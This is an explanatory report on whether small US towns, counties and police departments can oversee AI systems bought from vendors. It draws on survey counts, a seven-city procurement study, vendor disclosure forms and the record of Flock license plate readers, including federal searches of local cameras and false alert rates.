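# Whether small local governments can oversee vendor AI systems they cannot evaluate

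## What small local governments are and what oversight of a bought AI system requires

Most local governments in the United States are small. They maintain roads, run water systems, issue permits and sometimes employ police, often with no dedicated technology staff. They now use artificial intelligence (AI), nearly all of it from outside companies. Lawmakers and professional associations increasingly expect a government that uses AI to oversee it, which means keeping a list of its systems, questioning vendors, looking for errors and stepping in when something goes wrong. It is far from clear that a government can do this for a product that none of its staff can evaluate.

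People from larger places wrote much of the guidance. Former county technology and security chiefs compiled *Key Artificial Intelligence (AI) Issues Facing U.S. Counties* (2026) for the National Association of Counties (NACo). Its first step for the first 90 days is to form a steering committee that includes IT, legal, risk management and at least one elected official. In a 2024 handbook, the Michigan Municipal League provides a checklist for assessing AI tools and acknowledges early on that local governments often lack the resources and guidance to take up new technology. Texas law puts duties on every local government, while Maine has no AI law for municipalities.

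A small local government here means a town, county, school district or similar body with few or no technical staff. Staffing matters more than population, though most studies sort governments by population because it is easier to count. A vendor AI system is an AI product that a government buys, subscribes to or receives inside other software.

### How many there are

Alton Henley, dean of business at Montgomery College in Maryland, described one such government, a rural Indiana town of 1,200 people, in *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (Route Fifty, January 2026). The town's clerk-treasurer handles payroll, accounts payable, utility billing and building permits, takes the minutes at council meetings and answers residents' calls about potholes. She is also the technology officer by default, and she would fill nearly every seat on NACo's steering committee if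 the town set one up.

Henley's counts of these towns do not agree with each other. The headline figure is 16,000 municipalities under 5,000 people. Further down, Henley counts more than 10,000 with under 1,000 residents and another 4,000 between 1,000 and 5,000, which makes about 14,000. Official figures sit much closer to the second number. Hendrick (2020), in *Coping With Fiscal Shocks*, cites the 2017 Census of Governments, a count that the Census Bureau takes every five years, for 14,722 municipalities under 5,000 people, 12,646 of them under 2,500. Newer population estimates barely change the picture. Adding up the regional figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026) gives this distribution:

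| Population | Cities and towns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 14,624 | 75% |
| 5,000 to 49,999 | 4,049 | 21% |
| 50,000 to 249,999 | 719 | 4% |
| 250,000 and over | 91 | 0.5% |

Cities and towns are only part of local government. *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) counts 19,489 municipal governments in 2025, alongside 16,184 townships, 3,031 counties, 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts, which run particular services such as water or fire protection. Many counties are small too. NACo's *The County Landscape Executive Summary* (2024) reports that 2,108 counties have fewer than 50,000 residents and 720 have fewer than 10,000.

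All of these figures count governments, but small towns hold a smaller share of the population than their numbers suggest. Cities of 50,000 or more made up 4% of the total in 2019 and held nearly 39% of the US population, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *America a Nation of Small Towns* (2020). In Washington State, the 160 cities and towns under 5,000 are 57% of all municipalities and hold just under 4% of residents, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Pilot project* (2025). An oversight rule that small towns could not follow might therefore leave most of a state's municipalities out of compliance while affecting a small fraction of its people, which can be used to argue either for or against exempting small towns.

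A local government's duties do not shrink in proportion to its population. Krupp, the smallest municipality in Washington, has 45 residents, and AWC notes that towns like it provide many of the same essential services as their larger peers. They do so with smaller budgets. Hendrick calculates from the 2017 data that the median government serving fewer than 5,000 people spent about $529,000 a year on operations. One specialist who cost $130,000 a year would take about a quarter of that.

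### What anyone knows about their use of AI

The best-known survey comes from the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), the professional body for appointed local managers. It collected 635 responses in April and May 2024. According to ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, 9% of the governments that answered had an organization-wide AI policy, 10% had hired or appointed somebody to guide AI use, and 69% had taken none of the steps the survey listed. About half reported no AI use.

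The sources conflict on how many of the 635 respondents came from small towns. Henley writes that 12 came from municipalities with under 5,000 people, and that 83% of these (ten) called AI a priority and 92% (eleven) already used it. But ICMA reports that 10% of its respondents, about 60, came from communities with under 2,500 people, so 12 cannot be the total for those under 5,000. Henley may have used a subset of the responses, but the article doesn't explain the difference. Even ICMA's figure is a small sample, covering roughly one in 200 municipalities of that size.

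Who answered the survey is a bigger problem than how many did. Chief administrative officers and their assistants sent in the vast majority of responses, and the Indiana town has no such officer. Henley argues that association surveys reach the small towns with professional managers and miss the ones struggling to keep the water running, and that argument holds despite the bad count.

Later surveys do not provide good data on small local governments either. The most relevant is *What Municipalities Really Want* (Croce and Siddiki, 2025), which surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, a large share of them from rural towns and villages. A third reported that their governments already used AI tools, according to *New Research*, a summary from the state's association of counties (NYSAC), but the sample is small. The MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed about 2,000 state and local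 employees and found that 46% used AI at work and 17% used it daily, but it grouped employees of state agencies and big cities with everyone else. In a Public Technology Institute survey of local IT executives, 38% said their government was "not prepared at all" to use AI safely, American City & County reported. That survey left out towns without an IT executive.

Reporters at the Portland Press Herald read Maine's municipal codes and found in early 2026 that more than 20 of the state's nearly 500 municipalities had publicly acknowledged using AI, and that about half a dozen had a formal policy. The number using AI is surely higher, because a town whose software vendor had switched on an AI feature without telling it would not know to acknowledge it. Henley estimates that a proper national study, with a sample from the Census of Governments instead of a membership list, would cost roughly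 $200,000 and take nine months.

### The AI they have

Chat assistants are the easiest AI systems to see in small local governments. Sandra Fournier, who manages three towns in northern Maine (Mapleton, Castle Hill and Chapman), told the Portland Press Herald in early 2026 that she used ChatGPT to develop policies, polish ordinances, draft emails and manage a budget of nearly $6 million. She said that work that had taken hours took 15 minutes, but that the output is sometimes wrong and always needs a person to review it. The city of Centralia, Missouri, promoted a public meeting with a flyer of AI-altered images. The flyer illustrates *'It's not foolproof'*, a November report by Berlin (2026).

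Other AI comes inside products that a town already has. By early 2026, Gray, Maine, had Microsoft's Copilot assistant running on town computers and had begun using AI to write the official minutes of public meetings. Police cameras are a separate purchase with higher stakes. Lewiston, one of Maine's larger cities, installed about a dozen Flock Safety cameras in October 2025, which log the license plate, make and model of every passing vehicle. Houlton, a smaller place, installed a townwide camera network that broke the state's facial recognition law. Residents provided the oversight there, and the town agreed to take the network down in a settlement with them.

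Permit review is the least documented of these uses. Government Technology's *Beyond Limits* lists streamlined permitting among cities' uses of AI, and a few respondents to the 2024 ICMA survey wrote in that they had started to use AI for permit processing. Neither source documents a case in a town with one clerk. The most common use in the ICMA survey was in water and wastewater, which includes smart meters and leak detection and was reported by 19% of respondents.

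Small governments have begun to write rules for AI. Centralia adopted a policy for city staff in September 2026 (Berlin, 2026, *'An extra layer of protection'*). Ouray County, Colorado, approved its first AI policy in November, restricting how employees use AI and requiring training (Hanlon and Porter, 2026, *County signs off on artificial intelligence policy*). Most of the Maine policies tell employees to review AI-generated text and to keep residents' personal information out of the tools. These rules are sensible for a chatbot, where a person reads the draft before it is used, but they do much less for a water meter system, where the output may become a bill without anyone reading it.

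### Five tasks and one water bill

Overseeing a vendor AI system comes down to five tasks:

1. Knowing the system is in use.
2. Getting information about it, such as what it does, what data it works from and how often it is wrong.
3. Judging that information, which means deciding whether the vendor's evidence is good enough for this particular town.
4. Checking the system in operation, by comparing its output with the facts once it is running.
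5. Acting on the findings, whether by correcting errors, switching the system off or leaving the vendor.

An imaginary town of 3,000 people has sent out its water bills with the same software for ten years. The town is about the size of Norridgewock, Maine, where the town manager is also the clerk and the emergency manager. The vendor then issues an update that adds an AI feature, which estimates a household's water use whenever a meter reading is missing or looks wrong. The town bills the household based on that estimate.

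When a vendor adds AI features to software a government already uses, the council does not vote and nobody signs a contract, so the government misses the usual chances to ask questions. NACo recommends a registry of all AI systems in use and a review of every technology contract for AI. These steps would help only if somebody also read the release notes, or if the vendor had to send notice of new AI features in plain words. The first task, finding out what AI is in use, requires no technical skill, but it does require a person with an hour to spare and a vendor who is open about what has changed.

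If the manager does notice, she can write to the vendor to ask what the feature does, how the company tested it and whether the town can turn it off. Again, this takes no special training, since anybody can send a ready-made list of vendor questions, but getting answers takes leverage. NACo advises writing audit rights into the contract, but this contract is ten years old and has none, and losing a town with 1,200 water accounts would matter little to a software company.

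The vendor answers that its estimates fall within 10% of true use 95% of the time. Whether that is good depends on whose meters the company tested and on whether the errors are random or concentrated in the same houses. The estimates might be far less accurate in a town full of summer cabins than in the suburb that supplied the test data. To know to ask these questions, and to tell a real answer from marketing, somebody has to understand how such systems are built and measured. ICMA gives the example of an administrator in a community of 8,000 who receives a 100-page state funding update and has no policy analysts to interpret it. The same administrator would have to interpret a vendor's technical documentation.

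The manager can only partly check the feature in operation. Suppose the feature estimates 60 readings a month and the vendor's error rate holds, so that three of the 60 bills are off by more than 10%. If she has the public works crew read 20 of the 60 meters by hand, which is enough work to annoy them, there is still about a 29% chance of missing all three bad bills. If the crew does find one, she cannot tell whether it was bad luck or part of a pattern. But she knows which house has stood empty since the winter, and that a bill for 6,000 gallons there is absurd, which a tester in another state would not know. NACo suggests opening a channel for residents to report errors, which costs almost nothing and uses the same kind of knowledge.

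The last task requires the town's own authority. The town can refund the overcharge, turn the feature off if there is a switch, and decline to renew the contract. An outsider can only advise it to do these things. A short contract makes the town's threat to leave more believable, which is one reason NACo recommends initial terms of one or two years instead of the standard three to five.

Only the third task, and perhaps half of the fourth, is entirely technical. This helps small governments because the third task is also the easiest to share. If 300 towns run the same billing software, one competent reviewer could read the vendor's evidence for all of them. But the tasks depend on each other. A manager who cannot judge what the vendor sent her has little to act on, however much authority she has, and even a perfect review by someone else does not help a town that does not know it has the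 feature.

### What the cyber record can stand in for

Research on how governments buy AI is recent, and some of it, such as an interview study of seven US cities, covers places with far more staff than a town of 3,000. There is a longer record on cybersecurity in small places. Ransomware, a term that comes up often in that record, is malicious software that encrypts or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. A town that is attacked may lose its billing, payroll and records until it pays, restores its backups or rebuilds its systems.

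A managed service provider is a contractor that runs a client's computers and networks remotely, and small governments often hire one instead of technical staff. Because one provider has access to many clients' systems, a break-in at the provider can reach all of them, as happened to a group of Texas towns in 2019.

The comparison with cybersecurity is fair in several respects. The same clerks and councils are responsible for both, often for products from the same vendors. For example, the company that adds an AI feature to the billing software already held the town's data. A town that hires a managed service provider is also trusting work it cannot inspect. NACo, which calls counties frequent ransomware targets, advises them to extend their existing cybersecurity policies to AI instead of starting over.

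Faulty AI decisions are harder to notice than ransomware attacks. Ransomware victims generally find out fast because their computers stop working and somebody demands money, although quiet data theft is an exception. A faulty AI decision can pass for a correct one indefinitely, and a household with an inflated water bill probably just pays it. Governing's *Is Your Government Ready for AI?* recounts that New York City's chatbot for business owners at times gave out potentially illegal guidance. A shopkeeper who followed it would have had no reason to suspect anything. The UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* warns that chatbots of this type can make up answers and phrase them in the same natural language as true ones.

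The remedies also differ. Multi-factor authentication and tested backups are useful in any town, and a state technician can set them up without knowing anything about the place. No equivalent standard fix exists for a system that gets its estimates wrong on summer cabins. The cybersecurity record is therefore decent evidence of whether small governments can get outside help and what they do once they know something is broken. It offers very little evidence on the fourth task, checking a system that appears to be working.

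## How seven US cities buy and check AI

Cities buy AI under the same rules they use to buy pencils and school buses. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) studied how those rules work for AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, recording 23 hours of conversation. They also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. The cities are anonymous and the employees appear under pseudonyms.

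All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and five had no capacity to build their own. The other two were large cities whose IT staff had begun to experiment, according to *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with fuller quotations. All seven had IT staff whose duties included helping with technology purchases. A town of 3,000 usually has no such staff, so where these cities fail at one of the five oversight tasks, a small town working alone will usually fail too.

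### Six steps, and the ways around them

A full purchase has six steps. An employee plans what the city needs. The city publishes a request for proposals (RFP), which describes the need and invites vendors to bid. Staff review the bids and pick a winner. The city and the winner negotiate a contract. In some cities, the council votes on it. The city then starts using the system. Liz, a sourcing specialist, showed the researchers how staff reviewed bids for a past IT purchase. Ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to choose three for a live demonstration.

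The four steps between planning and use are where somebody can raise the subject of AI. An RFP can ask what data the vendor trained the system on, and the scorecard can give weight to the answer. The contract can oblige the vendor to fix faults or allow audits, and a council vote usually happens in public. But much of the AI in these cities came in by other routes, which miss some or all of those steps:

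| How the AI arrives | RFP and scoring | Contract negotiation | Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | Yes | Yes | In some cities |
| Cooperative purchasing | No, another government did it | Often none | Varies |
| Purchase below the cost threshold | No | No, the vendor's terms apply | Usually no |
| Free tool or donation | No | Usually no | Usually no |
| Update to software under contract | No | No, the old contract applies | No |

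Cost thresholds let employees buy cheap things on a government purchasing card without asking anyone. Olivia, a procurement director, explained them as a way to sort purchases by risk, with price as the proxy. Price is a reasonable proxy for office furniture but a poor one for AI, because a subscription that costs a few dollars a month can process the same resident data as a system that costs half a million dollars. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards," Charles, a chief data officer, told Johnson and colleagues. In another city, Adrian's IT department often found out about such purchases only afterward.

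The threshold in Adrian's city was a five-figure sum. Thresholds vary, and a small town's may be much lower. But the median town with under 5,000 people runs on about half a million dollars a year, so most of the software it is likely to buy would fall below a threshold of even $10,000. Such a town may normally buy software without going through the six steps.

Free tools are harder still to track, since they leave no record in the accounts. Adrian learned that an employee had been using a free transcription tool whose maker could collect what people said in meetings, including information about residents. Companies also give AI away on a larger scale. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how Palantir donated predictive policing software to the New Orleans police, who used it to help decide where to send officers. Because the city paid nothing,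 the deal did not trigger the usual council debate and approval. Council members did not know about it, and the public found out in 2018.

Cooperative purchasing, also called piggybacking, means buying under a contract that another government or a purchasing body has already negotiated. Hugo, the chief information officer of a large city, said the city had strong reasons to use state contracts because they are cheap and the state has already handled compliance. A state contract is quite possibly better than anything a town without a staff lawyer could negotiate alone. But cities often adopt these contracts unchanged, so later buyers also miss any questions about AI that the first buyer forgot to ask.

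The last route in the table is the one in the water billing example. Several cities learned of new AI features in their office software only from users, because the vendor had not told them. Jennifer, a privacy program manager in a large city, said the city had thousands of applications under contract and no standard term requiring vendors to announce new AI features.

A city can also buy a service that relies on AI without buying any software. One city hired a firm to grade the condition of its streets, to help decide where to spend construction money. The city signed what looked like an ordinary professional services contract and only learned later that the firm used its own AI model to assign the grades. A town of 3,000 that hires an engineering firm to rank its roads for repaving could easily be in the same position.

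These cities were therefore poor at the first oversight task, knowing what AI is in use. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues there said it had. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal process. The interviews show that staff often use other routes, but nobody counted purchases, so "most" is an informed impression.

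By the time of the interviews, three of the seven cities had set up an AI review run by IT staff, and some of them applied it to every tool regardless of price. Hana, an IT analyst in a large city, was fairly confident of catching new AI systems because every purchase went through one online system. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide that grew out of the interviews, describes a city that added a checkbox for AI to its purchase request form and another that surveyed staff anonymously about the tools they already used. Tempe, Arizona, has required an AI review for every acquisition since its council adopted a policy in June 2023. A town of any size could add a checkbox and run a survey at almost no cost, but it would also need someone to review the purchases that the checkbox flags.

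### Asking vendors, and grading the answers

Many of the employees did not know what to ask. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give wrong answers, because no one at the city thought to ask. The ordinary software checklist covers security, ease of use and whether a product works with the city's existing systems. Cities that rely on it are assuming that the program does what its maker built it to do, which is reasonable for a payroll calculator but not for a system that learns its rules from data. Emma, who worked in one of the smaller cities and had more than 15 years of experience with IT projects, worried that she could not protect the city from risks she did not understand.

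Cities that knew what to ask had trouble interpreting the answers. Jennifer's team asked vendors for their R-squared value but could not tell whether the number was good. R-squared measures how closely a model's estimates track the real values. A value of 1 means they match perfectly, and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average.

Suppose the maker of the water billing software reported an R-squared of 0.9. If monthly use across its test households had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3,000 gallons, the typical error would be about 950 gallons. In a town of similar houses, where the standard deviation is only 1,000 gallons, errors of the same size would give an R-squared of 0.1. So a clerk cannot look up in a table whether 0.9 is good enough.

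Several employees wanted someone to set thresholds for them. Eric, a chief privacy officer, thought a basic stamp of quality would help small jurisdictions most, since they have no capacity to run reviews. No such stamp existed, and neither did standard test datasets for government uses of AI. Vendors tested on their own private data, so a city could not compare two products even when both vendors answered its questions.

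Vendors often did not answer cities' questions. They said the information was proprietary, gave evasive replies or stopped responding to emails. Cities failed to learn whether a vendor would train its models on city data and how accuracy differed between demographic groups. Mari, a senior IT manager in a city of more than 500,000 people, said that companies would walk away from a deal because "they can sell that product to another city really easily." A town with 1,200 water accounts would have practically no leverage, since even a city of that size has little.

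Some vendors were helpful. One maker of autonomous drones was open about the conditions in which its product was inaccurate, and the city wrote its usage rules to avoid them. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories about unhelpful vendors.

In a follow-up study, *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed AI FactSheets. The AI FactSheet is a form of 23 open questions that vendors fill in when they want to join the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that shares AI templates. Twenty-two of the forms contained little or no information about training data. Twenty-one contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other vendors gave a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but none of the reported tests used a public dataset that a buyer could look at.

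People other than the buyer can read these forms, so a vendor may say more in a private call. But these vendors chose to join a scheme whose purpose is disclosure, so they are probably more forthcoming than average.

Kuehnert and colleagues also asked vendors why they withheld information. Some feared that competitors would obtain their written answers to a government through a public records request. Others could not answer because they had built their product on a larger company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and did not know what data that company had used. This complicates the 2025 paper's account of uncooperative vendors. When a small software firm has never seen the training data, a town would do better to ask how the finished product performed, and on whose records, because the firm can find that out itself.

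### Nobody's job after the contract

Most cities had to sign a contract before they could try the product, so they learned about its faults after they had started paying for it. After harms emerged during use, three interviewees regretted how they had negotiated a contract. In one city, staff who were struggling to reach a vendor discovered that the contract entitled them to five support calls.

Contracts also tended to leave open who would check that the system kept working. Hana's department wanted to know whether a gunshot detection system, which listens for shots and alerts the police, was still meeting the city's needs. The vendor supplied no performance evaluations and no guidance on doing them, so Hana and her colleagues created their own metrics and monitored the system themselves.

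Only four of the 19 interviewees described evaluating AI products on their own, and all four worked in cities of more than 500,000 people. Seven others thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job. But when one city asked its vendor for help checking whether employees were typing sensitive information into an AI tool, the vendor pointed to contract language that made this the city's responsibility.

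Johnson and colleagues side with the few who did the measuring themselves. They argue that vendors have little reason to report bad results and that a city's own employees are better placed to decide what is worth measuring. Both points are convincing, but they do not help a government with nobody to do the work. Jennifer, who worked for one of the better-staffed cities, said that she was not a technical person and would not be testing systems for bias.

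Not every check needs a specialist. A police department of any size could record whether officers responding to each gunshot alert found shell casings or a witness, and total the results each year. The total would miss shots that the system failed to detect, and a lack of casings does not prove that an alert was false, but the council would have a number that did not come from the vendor. Checks require expertise when the right answer is hard to observe, such as whether an algorithm gave a family too low a priority for a service.

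### The power to refuse

A vendor told Rebecca, the chief data and analytics officer of a medium-sized city, that basic information about how its model performed was proprietary, the same answer everybody else got. Unlike the others, her city had a council-adopted policy that barred AI purchases without an approved review and did not accept "proprietary" as an answer. Rebecca turned the product down, and the city did not buy it.

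Jennifer's city had compulsory reviews too. Any employee who wanted new software first had to open a ticket with the IT department. But Jennifer's team could only advise. She told the researchers that she could not make colleagues give up a product, despite the risks, so she approached them as a partner and accepted that other pressures would affect the decision. In cities where reviewers could only advise, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

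Rebecca needed hardly any technical skill to refuse. The vendor had given no accuracy figure to interpret, and anybody can see that a question has gone unanswered. A town clerk could apply the same rule with a standard list of questions and the council's backing. In terms of the five tasks, the power to act on a missing answer partly makes up for being unable to judge technical answers. Johnson and colleagues recommend that future work look at giving AI reviewers explicit power to reject a system, which seems one of the study's more useful ideas for small governments.

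This approach has limits. A vendor can answer the question with "90% accuracy based on internal testing", and a clerk who could not tell how little that means would accept it. Strict rules can also shut out products that a city wants. Buck, the chief technology officer of a large city, had required staff to make a reasonable effort to check that AI use did not break intellectual property law. A generative AI vendor replied that this disqualified it, and Buck was left wondering whether the city's standards were too high or the technology too risky. Rebecca's case is a single refusal in one city, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

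Refusing a product also gets much harder once a city is using it. One city stopped paying for the video service Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. But six interviewees described struggling to turn off AI features in software their city could not do without, and a veto over new purchases would not have helped them.

A small town would use this power differently. The manager of a town of 3,000 often signs every purchase herself, so she already has the authority that Jennifer lacked, and no police or parks department is large enough to buy without her approval. But she has no colleague to disagree with her. Reviewers in the bigger cities complained of department heads who saw a review as an obstacle and just wanted the technology. In a small town, the manager may be both the reviewer and the impatient department head, considering a tool that would save her ten hours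 a week. A written rule from the council would be useful mainly because it would bind her as well as the vendor.

### From 200,000 people to 3,000

The study mostly covers big cities. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and six in cities of 200,000 to 500,000. The other three worked in cities of under 200,000, which the researchers classed as small. One was a director of IT and another was an IT relationship manager, jobs that do not exist in most small towns. The researchers found their cities through professional contacts, and many of the people they met were already interested in governing AI. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that these cities "likely do not represent the majority of local governments". The interviews are also more than two years old, and some of the cities were writing their first AI rules at the time.

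The study therefore understates how hard most of the five tasks are for a town of 3,000. Even within the sample, employees of the smaller cities were less likely to know about outside resources or peer networks, and felt overwhelmed by the hype. The first task may be the exception. A large city has thousands of applications and dozens of people with purchasing cards. In a small town, a clerk who pays all the bills will see every subscription, which Adrian could not, though she will not see the free tools or the updates.

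Newer research mostly agrees, though little of it covers towns of this size. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes a survey of 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. AI use was already common among them, and the article warns that emerging policies and guidance are written for governments with staff and budgets that these places lack. The survey is a useful hint about small places but not a reliable measurement, because respondents volunteered and the University of Pittsburgh institute behind it also took part in the seven-city study.

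*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) looked at large and mid-sized cities and found none that developed complex AI entirely in-house, so the seven cities are not unusual in depending on vendors. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that flags students who may need help, found that the purchasing arrangement largely determines in advance what a school or college can do to make the product fairer. It also describes cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations bypassing review, but it takes that point from earlier research, so it is not separate confirmation. In *Fault Lines* (2026), British council employees reported similar skills gaps and wanted councils to share training and a checklist to use before buying. Most of their councils are far larger than a small American town.

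The smallest place in the FactSheet study was a city of a little over 20,000 people. Its finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to hear how a product would solve the city's problem. That was a sensible request, and vendors were more forthcoming on this subject than on any other. Of the 39 FactSheets, 16 earned the top score for explaining the product's purpose and limits, while most gave far less detail about whether the product worked.

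## License plate readers in small police departments

Someone has to decide to install a license plate reader, whereas a town can acquire a chatbot or a billing feature without deciding to. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, dominates the market. It had cameras in more than 4,000 communities in August 2025, according to an Associated Press report that Capitol Fax (2025) carried. A year later, the company counted more than 120,000 cameras in its network, as Watford (2026) reported for the news service Stateline.

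Each camera photographs passing cars. Software turns the plate into text and notes the make, the color and details such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. All of this goes into Flock's central database. The system alerts police when a plate matches a hot list, which covers stolen cars, wanted people and missing persons. Officers can also search the database by plate or description to see where and when cameras recorded a vehicle. The search can include the cameras of any other agency that shares its data.

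### What the town sets and what Flock sets

The town has formal control over who gets an account, how long Flock keeps the data (30 days by default) and which other agencies may search it. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, lists the sharing options: nobody, named agencies, agencies within a certain distance, the whole state or the whole country.

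A log records the user, agency, plate and typed reason for every search. Flock provides two such logs each month. The Organization Audit covers searches by the town's own officers, and the Network Audit covers searches of the town's cameras by everyone else.

Flock controls the rest, including which sharing options exist, their default settings, what the logs record and how well the software reads plates. It also limits outside scrutiny, as did the vendors that would not answer the seven cities' questions. The Washington researchers note that Flock, unlike its major competitors, has refused to let independent security analysts test its devices.

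The contract may also give Flock more control than the buyer intended. The Austin Office of the City Auditor warned in *APD License Plate Reader* that unclear wording might let Flock keep some scan data beyond the city's seven-day limit and share it with outside police.

### How towns learned who was searching

In May 2025, anonymous researchers used a public records request to get search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. According to The Urbanist, the technology news site 404 Media then reported that data from Flock cameras was reaching Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Local officers around the country had been running searches for ICE, and this became known only because they had typed words like "ICE" as the reason. The same month, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had self-administered an abortion. That search appears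 in the log for Prosser, a small city in Washington, with the reason "had an abortion, search for female".

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, answered in June that customers controlled the sharing: "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." He urged customers to use their audits.

Illinois banned sharing license plate data for abortion and immigration investigations in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). In June 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced an audit of data sharing at 12 local police agencies, the television station WAND reported. On August 25, Giannoulias announced that Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois cameras, and ordered Flock to shut off that access.

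Sharing had not been an entirely local decision. Langley said that Flock had paused its pilot programs with federal agencies the week before. In ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*, Giannoulias said that the company's leadership had not known about the Border Protection pilot. Flock conceded that it had "communicated poorly" and "inadvertently provided inaccurate information".

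The audit did not establish what the federal agents were looking for. Illinois Times reported a reply that they might have been investigating human trafficking or something else unrelated to civil immigration enforcement. Weeks later, Giannoulias's office found that police in Forest Park, Illinois, had also shared data with Border Protection, through a system from Motorola Solutions rather than Flock, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

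The Washington study, published on October 21, 2025, has the best evidence on small departments. The researchers asked 48 agencies for their logs and sharing settings, and analyzed records from 31 Flock customers. At least eight had turned on direct sharing with the Border Patrol at some point that year. The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten others that had not explicitly authorized it. This second group included Prosser, Black Diamond and Eatonville, a town of about 3,000 people. Between May 9 and August 24, Border Patrol users made thousands of searches that reached local cameras, giving reasons such as "immigration" and "investigation".

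The researchers could not tell how the Border Patrol got access. Flock might have given it access to the whole system, or the departments might have ticked a box called "National Lookup" without realizing that it covered federal agents. The sharing lists for Renton and Prosser included no federal or out-of-state agencies, but the two departments' logs contained Border Patrol searches, so a police chief who checked only the list would not have known about them.

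Few departments seem to have checked the logs. Police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they had not known about the searches until the researchers told them, according to GovTech's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Sedro-Woolley told the researchers that it had never run either report. Five other cities refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that the reports were not public records because their agencies had not reviewed them.

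### What changed in 2026

California has the most detailed record of what happened next. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a citizens' panel that examines local government, covered more than 500 cameras and included some very small towns in *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026). The jurors found no current sharing outside California and attributed this mostly to Flock's stricter defaults. The company removed nationwide sharing for California agencies in March 2025 and blocked new out-of-state links that June. Since December 2025, officers have had to choose an offense type from a list before searching.

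Flock asked its customers to review existing out-of-state links rather than cutting the links itself. By August 2026, El Cajon was the only California city that still had any. The state attorney general had sued the city in October 2025, and the case was continuing. In March 2026, Flock acknowledged that some networks in the state had been "inadvertently accessible" to outside agencies, according to Redwood City Pulse. Redwood City's police began to audit their own sharing after the newspaper asked for records in May.

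Some departments found problems themselves. Mountain View's internal audit found a nationwide search setting that Flock had enabled without the police department's permission, according to *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (2026), a summary on the campaign site Ban the Cams. In June, San Francisco police reported that their data had been searched about 300 times on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Both cities are much bigger than Eatonville.

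On August 13 Flock announced that it would recommend keeping data for seven days instead of 30 and would automatically suspend users whose searches looked abnormal. It will also require every police customer to adopt a set of accountability tools by the end of 2026 (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*). A new default, like the old ones, reaches every small town at once, whether or not anyone there reads the logs.

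### How often the alerts are wrong

The search logs cannot show whether the software reads plates correctly. One of the few accuracy measurements that did not come from Flock is from Roseville, California, a city far larger than the towns discussed here. The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) reports that the alerts were from 2023 and 2024, and that one innocent driver set off several because the software kept reading a 9 as an 8. Flock blamed older hardware and cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic than it recommends.

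That 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (Institute for Justice, 2026) reports that Flock claims to read 93% of plates correctly. Even if that is true, most alerts can be false, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose a million cars pass and 100 of them are wanted. The cameras catch about 93 of the wanted cars and misread 70,000 plates. Nearly all of those misreads match nothing on the hot list, so they trigger no alerts. But if just 200 of them happen to match a wanted plate, then 200 of the 293 alerts, or 68%, are false.

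Roseville's police say that no misread led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photo with the hot list, and an officer must then see the physical plate. A department can use the same comparison to measure the error rate without access to Flock's software. A department with four cameras could keep a tally on paper. As with gunshot alerts, the tally would leave out anything the system missed.

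An alert can also be wrong when the camera has read the plate correctly. In the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, Illinois, a citizens' oversight committee counted the results of eight Flock cameras over 21 months. The committee's chair reported that the cameras scanned more than five million plates, which led to 37 stops (Barnhart 2024, *May 2024 Flock Analysis*). Thirty-two of the stops were for stolen cars, and 15 of those were mistakes caused by out-of-date entries in the state's database. Every driver stopped by mistake whose race was reported to the committee was Black.

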